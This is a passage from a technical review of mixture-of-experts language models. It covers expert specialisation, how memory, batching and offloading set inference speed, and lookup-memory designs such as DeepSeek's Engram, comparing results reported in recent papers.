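The findings that each feature has one dominant expert and that each expert handles a mixture of features are compatible, because one expert can dominate many unrelated features. In layer 30 of Qwen3, the average expert dominates about 9,200 features, which can include both Python and Star Wars.

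The difference between selection and contribution may explain more of the disagreement. Lasy and colleagues studied the features that cause a token to be sent to an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues studied the features that the expert helps to produce. An expert might receive many kinds of token but contribute much only to those from Java code. It would then appear specialised when judged by its output, even though its input was mixed. Whether this happens is unknown, because the two groups studied different models.

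The standing committee looks less dominant by this measure too. Wang, Xu and colleagues report that three experts take 51 per cent of the routing weight in layer 46 of Qwen3. Zhuo and colleagues found that, in about the same layer, the ten experts with the most dominant features account for only 30 per cent of the links between features and dominant experts. A general core could still exist, because experts may receive a large weight on common words without dominating many features. A fair comparison would need the same texts for both measures, as one group took its measurements mainly at the last token of exam questions and the other used a broad mixture of texts.

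The studies also bear on different parts of the claim about knowledge nodes.

| Study | Main measurement | Part of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Herbst and colleagues | Single neurons for a concept, and each expert's strongest texts | Specialised |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Routing weight across nine fields, and the effect of blocking experts | Specialised, and indirectly separable |
| Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick | Whether similar vectors and texts use the same experts | Specialised |
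| Lasy and colleagues | Features that predict selection | Specialised |
| Falke and colleagues | Effect of balancing on experts for languages | Specialised, as a result of training choices |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Each expert's share of each feature | Localised and specialised |

The evidence for localisation applies to one layer at a time. Even if expert 50 supplies most of the Java features in layer 30, other layers will have their own experts for Java-related features, and knowledge of the language may be spread across all these layers. The studies also didn't test whether expert 50 could answer a question about Java without the other 127 experts in its layer, or whether using it alone would save time.

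Researchers still disagree about how coherent a typical expert is. Herbst and colleagues believe that one sentence usually describes it well enough, while Lasy and colleagues think that any single theme will leave out most of what it does. Researchers could combine the two approaches by counting the clusters among the features that each expert in Qwen3 dominates. This would show whether the Java expert is typical.

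It is also unclear whether adding more experts would give each one a clearer specialism. Lasy and colleagues cite work in which models with far more experts than usual had more interpretable routing, which fits their argument that too many micro-domains share too few experts. They add that one such design needs more experts than is efficient for a given amount of computation.

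## When does running fewer parameters make a model faster?

An MoE model leaves most of its weights unused for each token, whatever its experts specialise in. For a single user on suitable hardware, a model using a tenth of its weights answers roughly ten times as fast as it would using all of them. On a busy server, however, the same model may be slower than an ordinary, dense model of equal quality.

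### Where the time goes

Running a language model has four main requirements. The chip has to do about two arithmetic operations per active weight for each token. It also has to read those weights from memory into the circuits that do the arithmetic. If a model needs several chips, they have to send each other intermediate results. Finally, the operator has to pay for enough memory to store all the weights, including the ones a given token doesn't use.

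The model that Wang, Bhagia and Min trained has 14 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 28 GB of memory, but the chip reads only about 2 GB to process a single token. *The qs Inequality* (Adhinarayanan and Jayasena, 2026) uses a reference chip that reads 8,000 GB per second and does 2.25 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. On that chip, reading 2 GB takes 0.25 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond. A dense model with 14 billion weights would read all 28 GB, which takes 3.5 milliseconds. For one user, the MoE model could therefore be up to 14 times as fast, and nearly all of the gain would come from reading fewer weights rather than doing less arithmetic.

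This applies while the model is generating an answer. Each new token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read the weights again for every token. When the model processes a prompt, the chip can use each weight it reads for many tokens at once, so arithmetic usually limits the speed instead.

Experts do not reduce the work of the attention layers, which reread the key and value vectors of the earlier tokens at every step. The software keeps these vectors in a "KV cache". Each conversation has its own cache, which grows as the conversation gets longer.

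"Faster" can mean lower latency, the time one user waits, or higher throughput, the tokens per second the system produces for all users. A server raises throughput by processing tokens in batches, usually one token from each of many conversations. If the dense model needs 3.5 milliseconds to read its weights, it can produce at most about 290 tokens per second for one user. With 32 users, it still reads the weights only once per step, so it can produce about 9,100 tokens per second in total, and each user waits hardly any longer. According to *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026), latency rises only mildly while batches are small. As batches grow, the wait eventually becomes too long or the KV caches fill the memory.

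Even a large saving in the feed-forward layers speeds up only part of the work. Amdahl's law gives the overall effect. If a share p of the running time becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If the feed-forward layers take 60 per cent of the running time and become three times as fast, the whole model becomes 1/(0.4 + 0.2) = 1.67 times as fast. Even if those layers took no time, the model would be only 2.5 times as fast.

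### A batch needs many experts

Batching weakens the advantage of MoE models because different tokens use different experts. Suppose a layer has N experts and runs k of them for each token. If the router spreads tokens evenly, a token skips any given expert with probability 1 − k/N. All B tokens in a batch skip it with probability (1 − k/N)^B, provided that the router's choices are independent. The expected number of experts that the chip has to read is therefore

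N(1 − (1 − k/N)^B)

With 128 experts and 8 per token, this gives 8 experts for one token, about 52 for a batch of 8 and about 112 for a batch of 32. The table applies these counts to the example model, assuming nearly all its weights are in the experts.

| Batch size | Weights read per step, MoE model (GB) | Dense model with 1 billion weights (GB) | Dense model with 14 billion weights (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
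| 1 | 2 | 2 | 28 |
| 8 | 11 | 2 | 28 |
| 32 | 24 | 2 | 28 |

The MoE model reads as few parameters as the small dense model when serving one user, but almost as many as the large one when serving 32. Even with 32 users, it does only about a fourteenth of the large model's arithmetic.

Measurements suggest that the formula somewhat overstates the problem. *MoE-CAP* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) recorded which weights three models used on mathematics problems. At a batch size of 8, DeepSeek-R1 used 18 per cent of its parameters and Qwen1.5-MoE used 47 per cent. The formula predicts about 24 and 50 per cent once the weights that always run are included. Tokens evidently share experts more often than they would if experts were chosen independently for each token, and mathematics problems may be more alike than the requests on a public server. *XShare* (2026) reports that a batch of 32 needed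 62 per cent of all experts and a batch of 64 needed 95 per cent.

The speed of an MoE layer depends largely on how many different experts a batch uses. For moderate batches, *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) finds that the layer's time grows roughly in proportion to that number. Its method changes the routing so that tokens share more experts. *BASE* (2026) caps the number of experts for each batch and chooses them by estimating how much the layer's output would change without them. Both methods save time by keeping some tokens from using the experts the router would have picked, which can affect the model's answers.

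rrenaud's proposal to group similar queries could reduce the number of experts without changing the routing. If all 32 tokens in a batch used the same 8 experts, the chip would read 2 GB instead of 24. This is the clearest way in which specialisation by subject could make a model faster. But the saving depends only on the overlap, and tokens that shared experts because they were all prepositions would save just as much. The server would also need enough similar queries at the same moment. Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues (2025), in *Polar Sparsity*, describe an earlier method called Herd that groups texts with similar patterns of active neurons. It worked with batches of at most four, and they consider it difficult to find such matches among live queries.

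Very large batches favour MoE models again, because arithmetic then limits speed. The reference chip reaches this point when it uses each weight for about 280 tokens. A dense model needs a batch of about 280 tokens to do this. In the example model, each expert receives only one token in 16, so the batch must contain about 4,500. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* also estimates that MoE models need batches in the thousands.

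Batches of this size usually require many chips. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026) describes a system that spreads the model's 256 experts over 320 graphics processors. Each processor holds one expert, and the extra processors hold copies of the busiest experts. The operators revise this arrangement about every ten minutes as demand changes. At every MoE layer, the system has to send each token's vector to the processors that hold its experts and collect the results.

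### Choosing the dense model to compare

An MoE model can look fast or slow depending on which dense model it is compared with. The example MoE model does the same arithmetic per token as a dense model with 1 billion weights, but that comparison favors it on quality, because it has far more weights in which to store what it learns. It needs the same storage as a dense model with 14 billion weights, and that comparison favors it on speed because it does less arithmetic per token.

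In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) examined several ways of matching the models. They trained more than 280 dense and MoE models with up to 5 billion total parameters and fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) from the number of active parameters, the number of experts and the amount of training data.

With the same training computation, MoE models outperform dense models, and more experts are better. Training takes about 6 × (active parameters) × (training tokens) operations, so a model with fewer active parameters can train on more text with the same budget. For a budget of 10²² operations, the formula gives an optimal dense model with 18.8 billion parameters, trained on 88.6 billion tokens. With 32 experts per layer, the optimum is 12.2 billion active parameters and 136.9 billion tokens.

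An MoE model can outperform a dense model with the same total number of parameters, even though it uses only some of them for each token. Ludziejewski and colleagues compared models with 1.1 billion total parameters, trained with equal computation. The MoE models with two and four experts reached a lower loss than the dense model and needed 36 and 61 per cent fewer operations per token, respectively, when running. As a rule of thumb, an MoE model with up to eight experts beats a dense model of the same total size if its training text increases in proportion to its number of experts (for example, four times as much text for four experts). This rule assumes that the dense model trains on the best amount of text for its computing budget.

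A narrow field may not have that much extra text. The result also depends on the available memory, which has to hold the weights and the KV cache for 16,000 tokens. The table shows the number of experts that the formula recommends, where 1 means a dense model.

| Training operations | 24 GB of memory | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
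| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

A developer with a large training budget who wants the model to fit on a small device should therefore choose a dense model. The largest budgets in the table are well beyond those tested, so these recommendations are extrapolations. Ludziejewski and colleagues also studied only models that run one full-sized expert per token, and they counted operations rather than seconds. A later study from the Chinese company Tencent, *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), found in 446 experiments that the best share of active parameters falls as the total number of parameters grows.

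### Equal quality on a busy server

Someone choosing between two models usually wants to know which gives equally good answers sooner. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena, who work for the chipmaker AMD, analyse this case. They write q for the size of an equally good dense model divided by the MoE model's active parameters, and s for the share of experts that each token uses. If both models handle the same batch and the batch uses every expert, then

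weights read per token, MoE / dense = 1/(qs)

When qs is below 1, the MoE model reads more than the dense model it is compared with. For DeepSeek-V3, the paper sets q to 5, and s is 8/256, so the MoE model reads 1/(qs) = 6.4 times as much.

The condition that the batch uses every expert matters. If q is 5, the dense equivalent of the example model has 5 billion weights and reads 10 GB per step. The MoE model reads 2 GB for one token, 11 GB for a batch of 8, and 24 GB for a batch of 32. It therefore reads less than the dense model for batches of up to about six, and more for larger ones.

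Adhinarayanan and Jayasena then estimated the throughput of DeepSeek-V3 and a dense equivalent on 64 chips, giving each model the largest batch that would fit in memory. The dense model produced 2.1 times as many tokens per second with a context of about 1,000 tokens, 5.3 times as many with 16,000 and 4.5 times as many with 128,000. With long contexts, DeepSeek-V3 was slowed mostly by reading weights and KV caches. With the shortest, it was slowed by communication. For every unit of time its arithmetic took there, reading from memory took 3 and communication added 17, while the dense model needed 10 units for arithmetic and no communication. By these figures, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about three times as fast as the dense model if communication had taken no time.

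These results come from a model of the hardware, not from timed runs. The value of 5 for q is also an assumption, based mainly on older MoE models. The calculation multiplies q by 8/256 of DeepSeek-V3's total parameters, which gives a dense model of about 105 billion parameters. But DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, because attention and a shared expert always run, and five times that is 185 billion. Using the 105-billion-parameter model for the comparison makes dense models look faster.

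They acknowledge that MoE models read less when the batch is close to one, but they expect batches that small only with contexts of tens of millions of tokens, because they chose to fill the memory with as many conversations as possible. On a personal computer with one user, the batch is one however long the context is.

### Measurements on a laptop and a small board

In *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026), Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues at the University of New Brunswick compared the speed of OLMoE with that of three dense models in this single-user setting. They ran the models on an Apple laptop and on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots. All four models used weights compressed to about four bits each.

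| Model | Parameters (billions) | File size (GB) | Laptop, tokens per second | Jetson, tokens per second | Jetson, joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 | 0.81 | 127.4 | 33.4 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 0.99 | 88.0 | 24.6 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.0 | 1.71 | 59.9 | 15.4 | 0.93 |
| OLMoE | 6.9 (1.3 active) | 4.21 | 114.5 | 22.9 | 0.96 |

On the laptop, OLMoE was 10 per cent slower than the smallest dense model and nearly twice as fast as Gemma. On the Jetson, it was 31 per cent slower than the smallest model and used about twice as much energy per token.

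Alfarizy and colleagues conclude that on devices with slow memory, a model's resource use depends on its total parameters instead of its active ones. This fits their memory measurements but not their speed measurements. OLMoE's file is about five times the size of Llama's, so if the Jetson had read the whole file for each token, OLMoE should have produced about 6 tokens per second, but it produced 23. Its active weights take up about 0.8 GB, roughly as much as the whole Llama file, so reading only those weights would give a speed similar to Llama's, which is much closer to the measured result.

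The energy result is less clear. OLMoE filled the Jetson's 8 GB of memory and ran only because the system moved some data into compressed storage, which may have taken extra time and energy. The router took less than 9 per cent of the computing time within the MoE layers, so it was not the main cause of the slowdown. The researchers didn't measure the quality of the answers, so we can't tell from their results whether OLMoE was faster than an equally good dense model.

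### Measurements on servers

For larger systems, Jiang and colleagues built the *MoE-CAP* benchmark, which measures cost, accuracy and performance. They found that systems usually do well on two of these by doing worse on the third. A common measure of how well a system uses its memory bandwidth assumes that the chip reads every expert at each step. Jiang and colleagues correct this by counting only the experts that a batch activates.

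By their estimate, DeepSeek-R1 needs 1,040 GB per second of memory bandwidth to produce a token every tenth of a second for one user. If a large batch activates every expert, it needs 18,901 GB per second to keep the same pace. This is why enthusiasts can run very large MoE models at home, while companies that serve many users need far more expensive machines.

The cost of running an MoE model also depends on much more than its number of active parameters. In May 2026, SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* reported tests of Kimi, an MoE model with about a trillion parameters. On the same type of Nvidia processor, at 40 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost $0.397 with one four-bit number format and $0.154 with another. The number of active parameters was the same, but the processor has special circuits for the cheaper format. The tests did not compare Kimi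 with a dense model.

### Reading experts from disk

An MoE model can keep experts in a computer's ordinary memory or on a solid-state drive, instead of in fast memory, and fetch them when the router picks them. This is called offloading. It saves money, but fetching an expert takes much longer than reading it from fast memory.

Jiang and colleagues ran the model Qwen3-30B-A3B with two programs, SGLang and MoE-Infinity. SGLang kept the whole model on graphics processors and took 0.058 seconds per token. MoE-Infinity offloaded experts and took 0.15 seconds, but on hardware that cost nearly 60 per cent less. The model's accuracy on the test questions was 91.1 per cent with both programs. With a larger Qwen model, a compressed version that stayed on the graphics processors was over 75 times as fast as the offloaded one but drew only 2.7 times as much power, so it used far less energy per token.

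*CCAMoE* (2026) explains that the delay is hard to hide when a model generates an answer for one user, because the processor has little arithmetic to do during a fetch and can't start the next token until it finishes the current one.

Even so, offloading lets computers run some models they otherwise could not. In March 2026, Willison (2026) described hobbyists who ran Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion parameters, on a machine with 48 GB of memory by reading experts from the drive for each token. Someone else ran it on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second. According to *PagedMoE* (2026), the model uses 10 of 512 experts in each MoE layer, which amounts to 7.55 billion of the 386.55 billion parameters in its experts.

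A rough calculation shows why this works. At two bits per weight, the 7.55 billion parameters take up about 1.9 GB. The laptop in the blog post *Zero Python, Zero Frameworks, 397 Billion Parameters* (2026) has a drive that reads 17.5 GB per second, so it could fetch these weights about nine times a second, or more often if some were already in memory. The post reports 5.74 tokens per second. A dense model of the same total size would require reading about 99 GB per token, which would take almost six seconds. But compressing the laptop's model to two bits made it unreliable at writing the structured text that other programs need. The four-bit version worked properly but was slower.

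Fetching the experts early would help, but the router chooses a layer's experts only after the previous layer has finished. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Other Half of the Memory Wall*, train a small network to predict each layer's experts one token ahead. The system uses the predicted experts even if the original router would have picked others, so it never has to stop and load different ones. The paper reports about 20 tokens per second for a model with 35 billion parameters in 3 GiB of active memory, with accuracy a few points below the uncompressed original.

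These are the developers' own figures, and their meaning depends on what each system was compared with. For example, *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026) reports 1.9 to 15.5 times the throughput of existing systems. This shows that one way of offloading is faster than others, but not that offloading is faster than keeping the whole model in fast memory.

Offloading would be easier if a whole conversation used the same few experts, because the system could fetch them once. Apple's system works this way, picking its memory blocks once per text. A standard router chooses experts again for every token, so the software can only keep recently used ones in memory in case the router picks them again.

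### Skipping neurons in a dense model

A dense model can also save work if many of its neurons are inactive. In the original type of feed-forward layer, the ReLU sets many activations to exactly zero. A neuron with zero activation adds nothing to the output, so the chip doesn't need to read its column of W₂. If software can predict which activations will be zero, it can skip the matching rows of W₁ as well.

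MoEfication, proposed in 2021, exploits this by sorting a trained model's neurons into groups and using a router to pick the groups that each input needs. Deja Vu, which followed in 2023, predicts which individual neurons are needed instead of choosing groups. It suited models of that time, in which more than 90 per cent of feed-forward activations could be zero, according to Shrestha and colleagues.

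Most newer models use a different layer called SwiGLU. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples and gives the formula, which in the notation used so far is

y = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. SiLU is a smooth function that makes many negative numbers small but rarely exactly zero, so software has to treat small values as zero, which changes the output slightly.

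The product of the two lists is the best guide to which neurons matter, but *SGA-Sparse* (2026) points out that the chip has already used W_gate and W_up by the time it has this product. Suppose 90 per cent of the neurons are unimportant and the three matrices are equally large. Skipping those neurons in W_down alone leaves 70 per cent of the weights to read, so the layer can become at most 1.43 times as fast. If the software decides from the gate alone, it can skip them in W_up as well, which leaves 40 per cent of the weights to read and raises the limit to 2.5 times.

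*Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) comes close to this limit. With 90 per cent of neurons inactive, its feed-forward layers ran on a graphics processor 2.06 times as fast with an ordinary gate and 3.31 times as fast with a gate that has fewer parameters. The tests used 32-bit numbers, which take more memory than the formats most deployed models use. If the feed-forward layers took 60 per cent of the running time, making them 2.06 times as fast would make the whole model about 1.45 times as fast.

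Developers can also choose an activation function that produces exact zeros. *BitSparse* (2026) found that about 93 per cent of the feed-forward activations were zero in Nemotron-H, an eight-billion-parameter model that squares the output of ReLU.

Batching reduces these savings for the same reason as in MoE models. If each token independently activated 7 per cent of the neurons, a batch of 8 would need about 45 per cent of them, and a batch of 32 about 90 per cent. In tests on OPT-66B, an older model from Meta, Shrestha and colleagues found that batching reduces the savings mainly in the deeper layers. In the earliest layers, a token activates fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons on average, and even large batches leave many unused.

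Attention heads differ because each conversation has its own KV cache. If one conversation doesn't need a head, the chip can skip that part of its cache even if other conversations need the same head. Shrestha and colleagues trained small networks to predict which heads would produce the largest outputs, and ran only those heads in every layer after the first. The largest gains in throughput were 2.2 times for OPT-66B, which used 30 per cent of its heads and also skipped neurons, 1.85 times for Llama 2 with half its heads, and 1.51 times for Llama 3.1 70B with 62.5 per cent of its heads. They skipped only heads in the Llama models because skipping neurons offered little benefit.

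Even when a batch needs almost every neuron in the feed-forward layers, each token needs only a few, so software may still be able to reduce the arithmetic. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) presents programs for this case and reports gains in training and inference. According to the paper, earlier studies often timed single feed-forward layers on older hardware, in conditions where reading the weights limited speed.

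All of these methods work whether or not a neuron, head or expert has a recognisable subject. The software skips neurons with small activations and heads with small outputs.

Skipping parts of a model can still lower its accuracy on questions that test knowledge. Shrestha and colleagues describe the average loss of accuracy as within 1 per cent, but for the two Llama 2 models it was 1.4 percentage points. The loss was larger on the MMLU exam questions, where the smaller Llama 2 model fell from 41.8 to 35.6 per cent with half its heads, and the larger from 52.1 to 47.3. Scores on several easier tests of common sense hardly changed.

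## Does a trained lookup memory improve a model at the same cost?

Engineers can also let a model store more without extra arithmetic by giving it a large table of learned vectors, from which it reads only a few rows for each token. Such a table comes closest to literal retrieval inside a model, because the software looks up an entry instead of computing it. In a comparison by DeepSeek, a model with a table did better than an MoE model with the same number of parameters and the same amount of arithmetic per token. Smaller tests by other groups had mixed results. The table made the model slightly slower in both available sets of timings.

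### One slot in a million

The main difficulty with a large table is finding the right row. A feed-forward layer compares the token's vector with every neuron's key, which would take far too long with a million rows.

Lample and colleagues solved this problem in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019). Their layer splits the query vector q into two halves, q₁ and q₂, and has two sets of 1,024 half-keys. Each slot in the table belongs to one pair of half-keys, aᵢ from the first set and bⱼ from the second, and its score is

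score(i, j) = q₁ · aᵢ + q₂ · bⱼ

The two sets of 1,024 half-keys form 1,048,576 pairs, so the layer can address over a million slots while scoring only 2,048 half-keys. To find the 32 best slots, it takes the 32 highest-scoring half-keys from each set, adds the two scores in each of the 1,024 pairs they form, and keeps the 32 pairs with the highest totals. A half-key outside the best 32 in its set can't be in the top 32 pairs, because 32 others would score higher with the same partner. The layer then adds up the values in the chosen slots, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

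Berges and colleagues at Meta scaled this design up in *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024). They reported gains over dense models and over MoE models of equal size and computation, especially on factual questions. Successors such as UltraMem also search with a query vector.

In other recent designs, the text itself determines which row to look up, so no search is needed. *FactorEngram* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes several, including STEM, which looks up a vector for each individual token. Software can work out these row numbers before the model runs, whereas a product-key memory has to wait for the layer's query vector.

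### How Engram looks up a phrase

Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University (2026) extended this idea from single tokens to short phrases with a module called Engram, described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. They argue that ordinary transformers waste layers rebuilding familiar names. In an example they take from earlier work, a model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". Its vector for the last word stands for Wales, the country, in the first two layers, a royal title by layer 4, and Diana herself only in layer 6. A lookup table could supply much of this information in one step.

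Engram does the following at each position in the text:

1. It replaces tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space with one shared number. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23 per cent.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three. If every word is one token, these are "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".
3. It applies a hash function, a fixed formula that turns any sequence into a row number. There are eight such functions for each length, each with its own table, so the module reads 16 short rows and joins them into one vector, e.
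4. It decides how much of e to use by comparing it with h, the token's current vector in the model.
5. It mixes the result slightly with those of earlier positions and adds it to the residual stream.

The fourth step uses a gate, a number α between 0 and 1:

α = σ( norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d ), output = α W_V e

W_K and W_V are learned matrices, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and d is the number of components in h. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a match of 3 gives a gate of 0.95 and −3 gives 0.05. Because h has already passed through at least one attention layer, it contains information about the wider text. If the entry for "the bank" is mostly about money and the text is about a river, the gate can block most of that entry.

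The gate depends on the context, but the row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the system can fetch the rows from the computer's ordinary memory while the graphics processor is still working on earlier layers. An MoE system can only predict which experts it will need.

### Experts or table rows

Adding a table to a model makes it larger, so an improvement might come from the extra parameters alone. Cheng and colleagues therefore kept the total number of parameters and the number active per token constant, and varied how they divided the inactive parameters between experts and table rows. In the larger of two setups, the models had about 9.9 billion parameters, of which 993 million were active per token.

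The loss was 1.7248 with all the inactive parameters in experts and 1.7109 with about a fifth of them in the table, a reduction in perplexity of about 1.4 per cent. Moving many more parameters to the table raised the loss again. The best share was 20 to 25 per cent in both setups, but both had about ten times as many total parameters as active ones, so the best share might differ at other ratios.

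The curve also shows that a table can replace many of the experts with about the same loss as experts alone, which happened when the table held about 60 per cent of the inactive parameters. In the smaller setup, the model then had 46 experts instead of 106. By a rough calculation, over half of its 5.7 billion parameters could sit in cheaper, ordinary memory.

In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues enlarged the table from about 258,000 slots to 10 million and left the rest of the model unchanged. The loss fell steadily, following a power law. The larger tables added as many as 13 billion parameters, so the experiment shows that a bigger table helps, but not that it is the best use of the extra storage.

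### The comparison at 27 billion parameters

For the main test, Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. Both had 26.7 billion parameters, with 3.8 billion active. The MoE model had 72 experts per layer, not counting two that always ran. The Engram model had 55, and the freed parameters went into a lookup memory of 5.7 billion parameters, split between layers 2 and 15 of the model's 30 layers. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

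| Test | Content | MoE | Engram | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 | +3.0 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 50.9 | 55.9 | +5.0 |
| TriviaQA | Short factual questions | 48.8 | 50.7 | +1.9 |
| PopQA | Short factual questions | 19.2 | 19.4 | +0.2 |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 28.3 | 30.7 | +2.4 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 37.8 | 40.8 | +3.0 |
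| CCPM | Matching classical Chinese poetry | 79.6 | 87.1 | +7.5 |

The paper's abstract gives the gain on MMLU as 3.4 points, but the detailed results show 3.0. The larger figure matches the gain on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the test.

Engram did better on all of these tests, but it improved less on the two that most directly measure factual knowledge than on the reasoning problems, which is odd for a store of facts. Enlarging the table to 18.5 billion parameters raised the PopQA score to 21.2 and the TriviaQA score to 51.8, so more storage seems to help slightly with facts. It also lowered the HumanEval score to 38.4, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to too little training for a table of that size.

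The researchers attribute the gains in reasoning to Engram freeing layers for other work. When they read a prediction from each layer, the predictions from Engram's early layers were closer to its final prediction than the MoE model's early predictions were to its own. At the ends of names, Engram's internal vectors at layer 5 most resembled the MoE model's at about layer 12. In tests with smaller models, a single table worked best at layer 2 and was less useful in later layers, as we'd expect if it replaces work that early layers do on phrases.

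This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because similar vectors at the end of a name show only that the model has recognised the name sooner. They don't show that it uses the remaining layers to reason. A direct test would check whether removing a few late layers reduces the Engram model's performance less than the MoE model's.

Cheng and colleagues also expected the table to free attention for distant parts of a text. They trained both models on long documents, then tested them on finding several pieces of information hidden in a long text. The MoE model found 84.2 per cent and Engram found 97.0 per cent. Engram kept this lead even when the researchers started from an earlier version of Engram whose loss was no better than the MoE model's.

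### Switching the memory off

To find out what the table contributes, Cheng and colleagues suppressed its output in a trained model and left everything else unchanged. On factual tests, the model kept 29 to 44 per cent of its original score, and it kept the least on TriviaQA. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text, it kept 81 to 93 per cent. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge.

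The result shows that the model depends on the table for factual questions, but the conclusion goes further. The weakened Engram model kept 29 per cent of a TriviaQA score of about 51, or roughly 15. The dense model that Cheng and colleagues trained for comparison scored 33 with only 4.1 billion parameters and no table. The weakened model has about five times as many parameters outside the table, so it probably still contains many facts that it can no longer retrieve.

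Suppose the table identifies who "Princess of Wales" refers to, and later layers supply the year of her wedding. Without the table, the model can't answer when she married, although the date is still in its weights. This is consistent with the causal tracing experiments, which showed that a model gathers information about a subject at the last word of its name. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing the table also gives the later layers inputs unlike those in training. They therefore focus on facts and reading comprehension, since results for mixed skills would be harder to interpret.

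The table partly fits the description of a knowledge node. It is easy to identify, and the model relies on it far more for recalling facts than for reading. But it can't answer a question by itself, and the rest of the model works badly without it.

### Does a slot hold a fact or a phrase?

The information a row can store depends on when the model reads it. Engram looks up rows using only the last two or three tokens, so a row for "capital of Ireland" can push the model towards "Dublin". If someone writes "Ireland's capital city is", the last three words are "capital city is", which could refer to any country. The table could still add information about Ireland when the model reads its name, but attention would then have to carry that information forward, and other layers would have to pick out the capital.

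In the examples shown by Cheng and colleagues, the gates open at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way", but also at the end of "By the way", which states no fact. The model computes eight gates per token, and the researchers chose to display those that best matched recognisable phrases. The examples still suggest that the table stores familiar phrases, including some names.

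However, different phrases have to share rows. The settings of the 27-billion-parameter model imply tables of about 2.3 million rows each. After similar tokens are merged, the vocabulary has about 99,000 entries, which allows nearly 10 billion pairs. On average, more than 4,000 possible pairs share each row, and far more sequences of three do. Most of these sequences never occur in real text, but many common ones must still share rows.

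The eight hash functions reduce the problem. Two phrases may share a row in one table, but they are extremely unlikely to share rows in all eight, so almost every phrase has its own combination of rows. During training, every phrase that uses a row adjusts it, and the model has to recover the right meaning from the combination. This resembles superposition, except that a fixed formula determines which phrases share rows.

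Yang and colleagues object that this sharing has nothing to do with meaning. Unrelated phrases can share rows, and phrases with similar meanings do so only by accident. They also point out that one gate can only turn a whole entry up or down. If the entry for "the bank" contains both the financial and the river meaning, the gate can't let through just one. Their design stores each phrase as a mixture of shared components and gives each component its own gate.

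Other papers look at removing the collisions. *TF-Engram* (2026) argues that shared slots make the model's knowledge of a phrase less precise, and proposes separate entries for each phrase in larger, slower storage. *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026) gives the most frequent phrases their own rows, because a few phrases account for most lookups. It tests whether removing those collisions improves training when the number of parameters is controlled.

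None of these designs has a table with a section for one subject, such as chemistry or New Jersey. Engram scatters each subject's phrases across all the rows of its table, so an engineer can't load only one subject's rows the way they could load a plug-in knowledge module.

### Smaller tests by other groups

Two groups trained models with and without their own versions of Engram. *Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research Asia, compares Engram with MoE models that have the same number of trainable and active parameters. Yang and colleagues, at the Chinese company Baidu, added Engram to dense models, which made them larger. In the table below, higher average scores and lower perplexities are better.

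| Study | Model size without table | Measure | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory Grafting* | 0.92 billion | Average score (%) | 45.62 | 45.03 |
| *Memory Grafting* | 2.8 billion | Average score (%) | 51.95 | 52.43 |
| Yang and colleagues | 340 million | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 23.19 | 22.29 |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 billion | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 15.57 | 15.60 |

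These gains are much smaller than those DeepSeek reported, and two of the four are slightly negative. The loss in the smallest MoE model comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the score fell from 55.9 to 47.0. On the other eight tests, Engram was ahead by about half a point. The result at one billion parameters is harder to discount, because a table of two billion extra parameters did not improve perplexity and raised the average score on other tests by only 0.2 points.

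Yang and colleagues didn't reproduce the benefit for long texts either. In the hardest of their three search tests, Engram lowered accuracy from 22.1 to 15.0 per cent in the smaller model and from 25.7 to 16.6 per cent in the larger one. By default, they insert memory at layers 10 and 12, much later than the layer DeepSeek found best. If they put Engram there too, it may have been at a disadvantage. All these models are also far smaller than DeepSeek's and were trained on less text.

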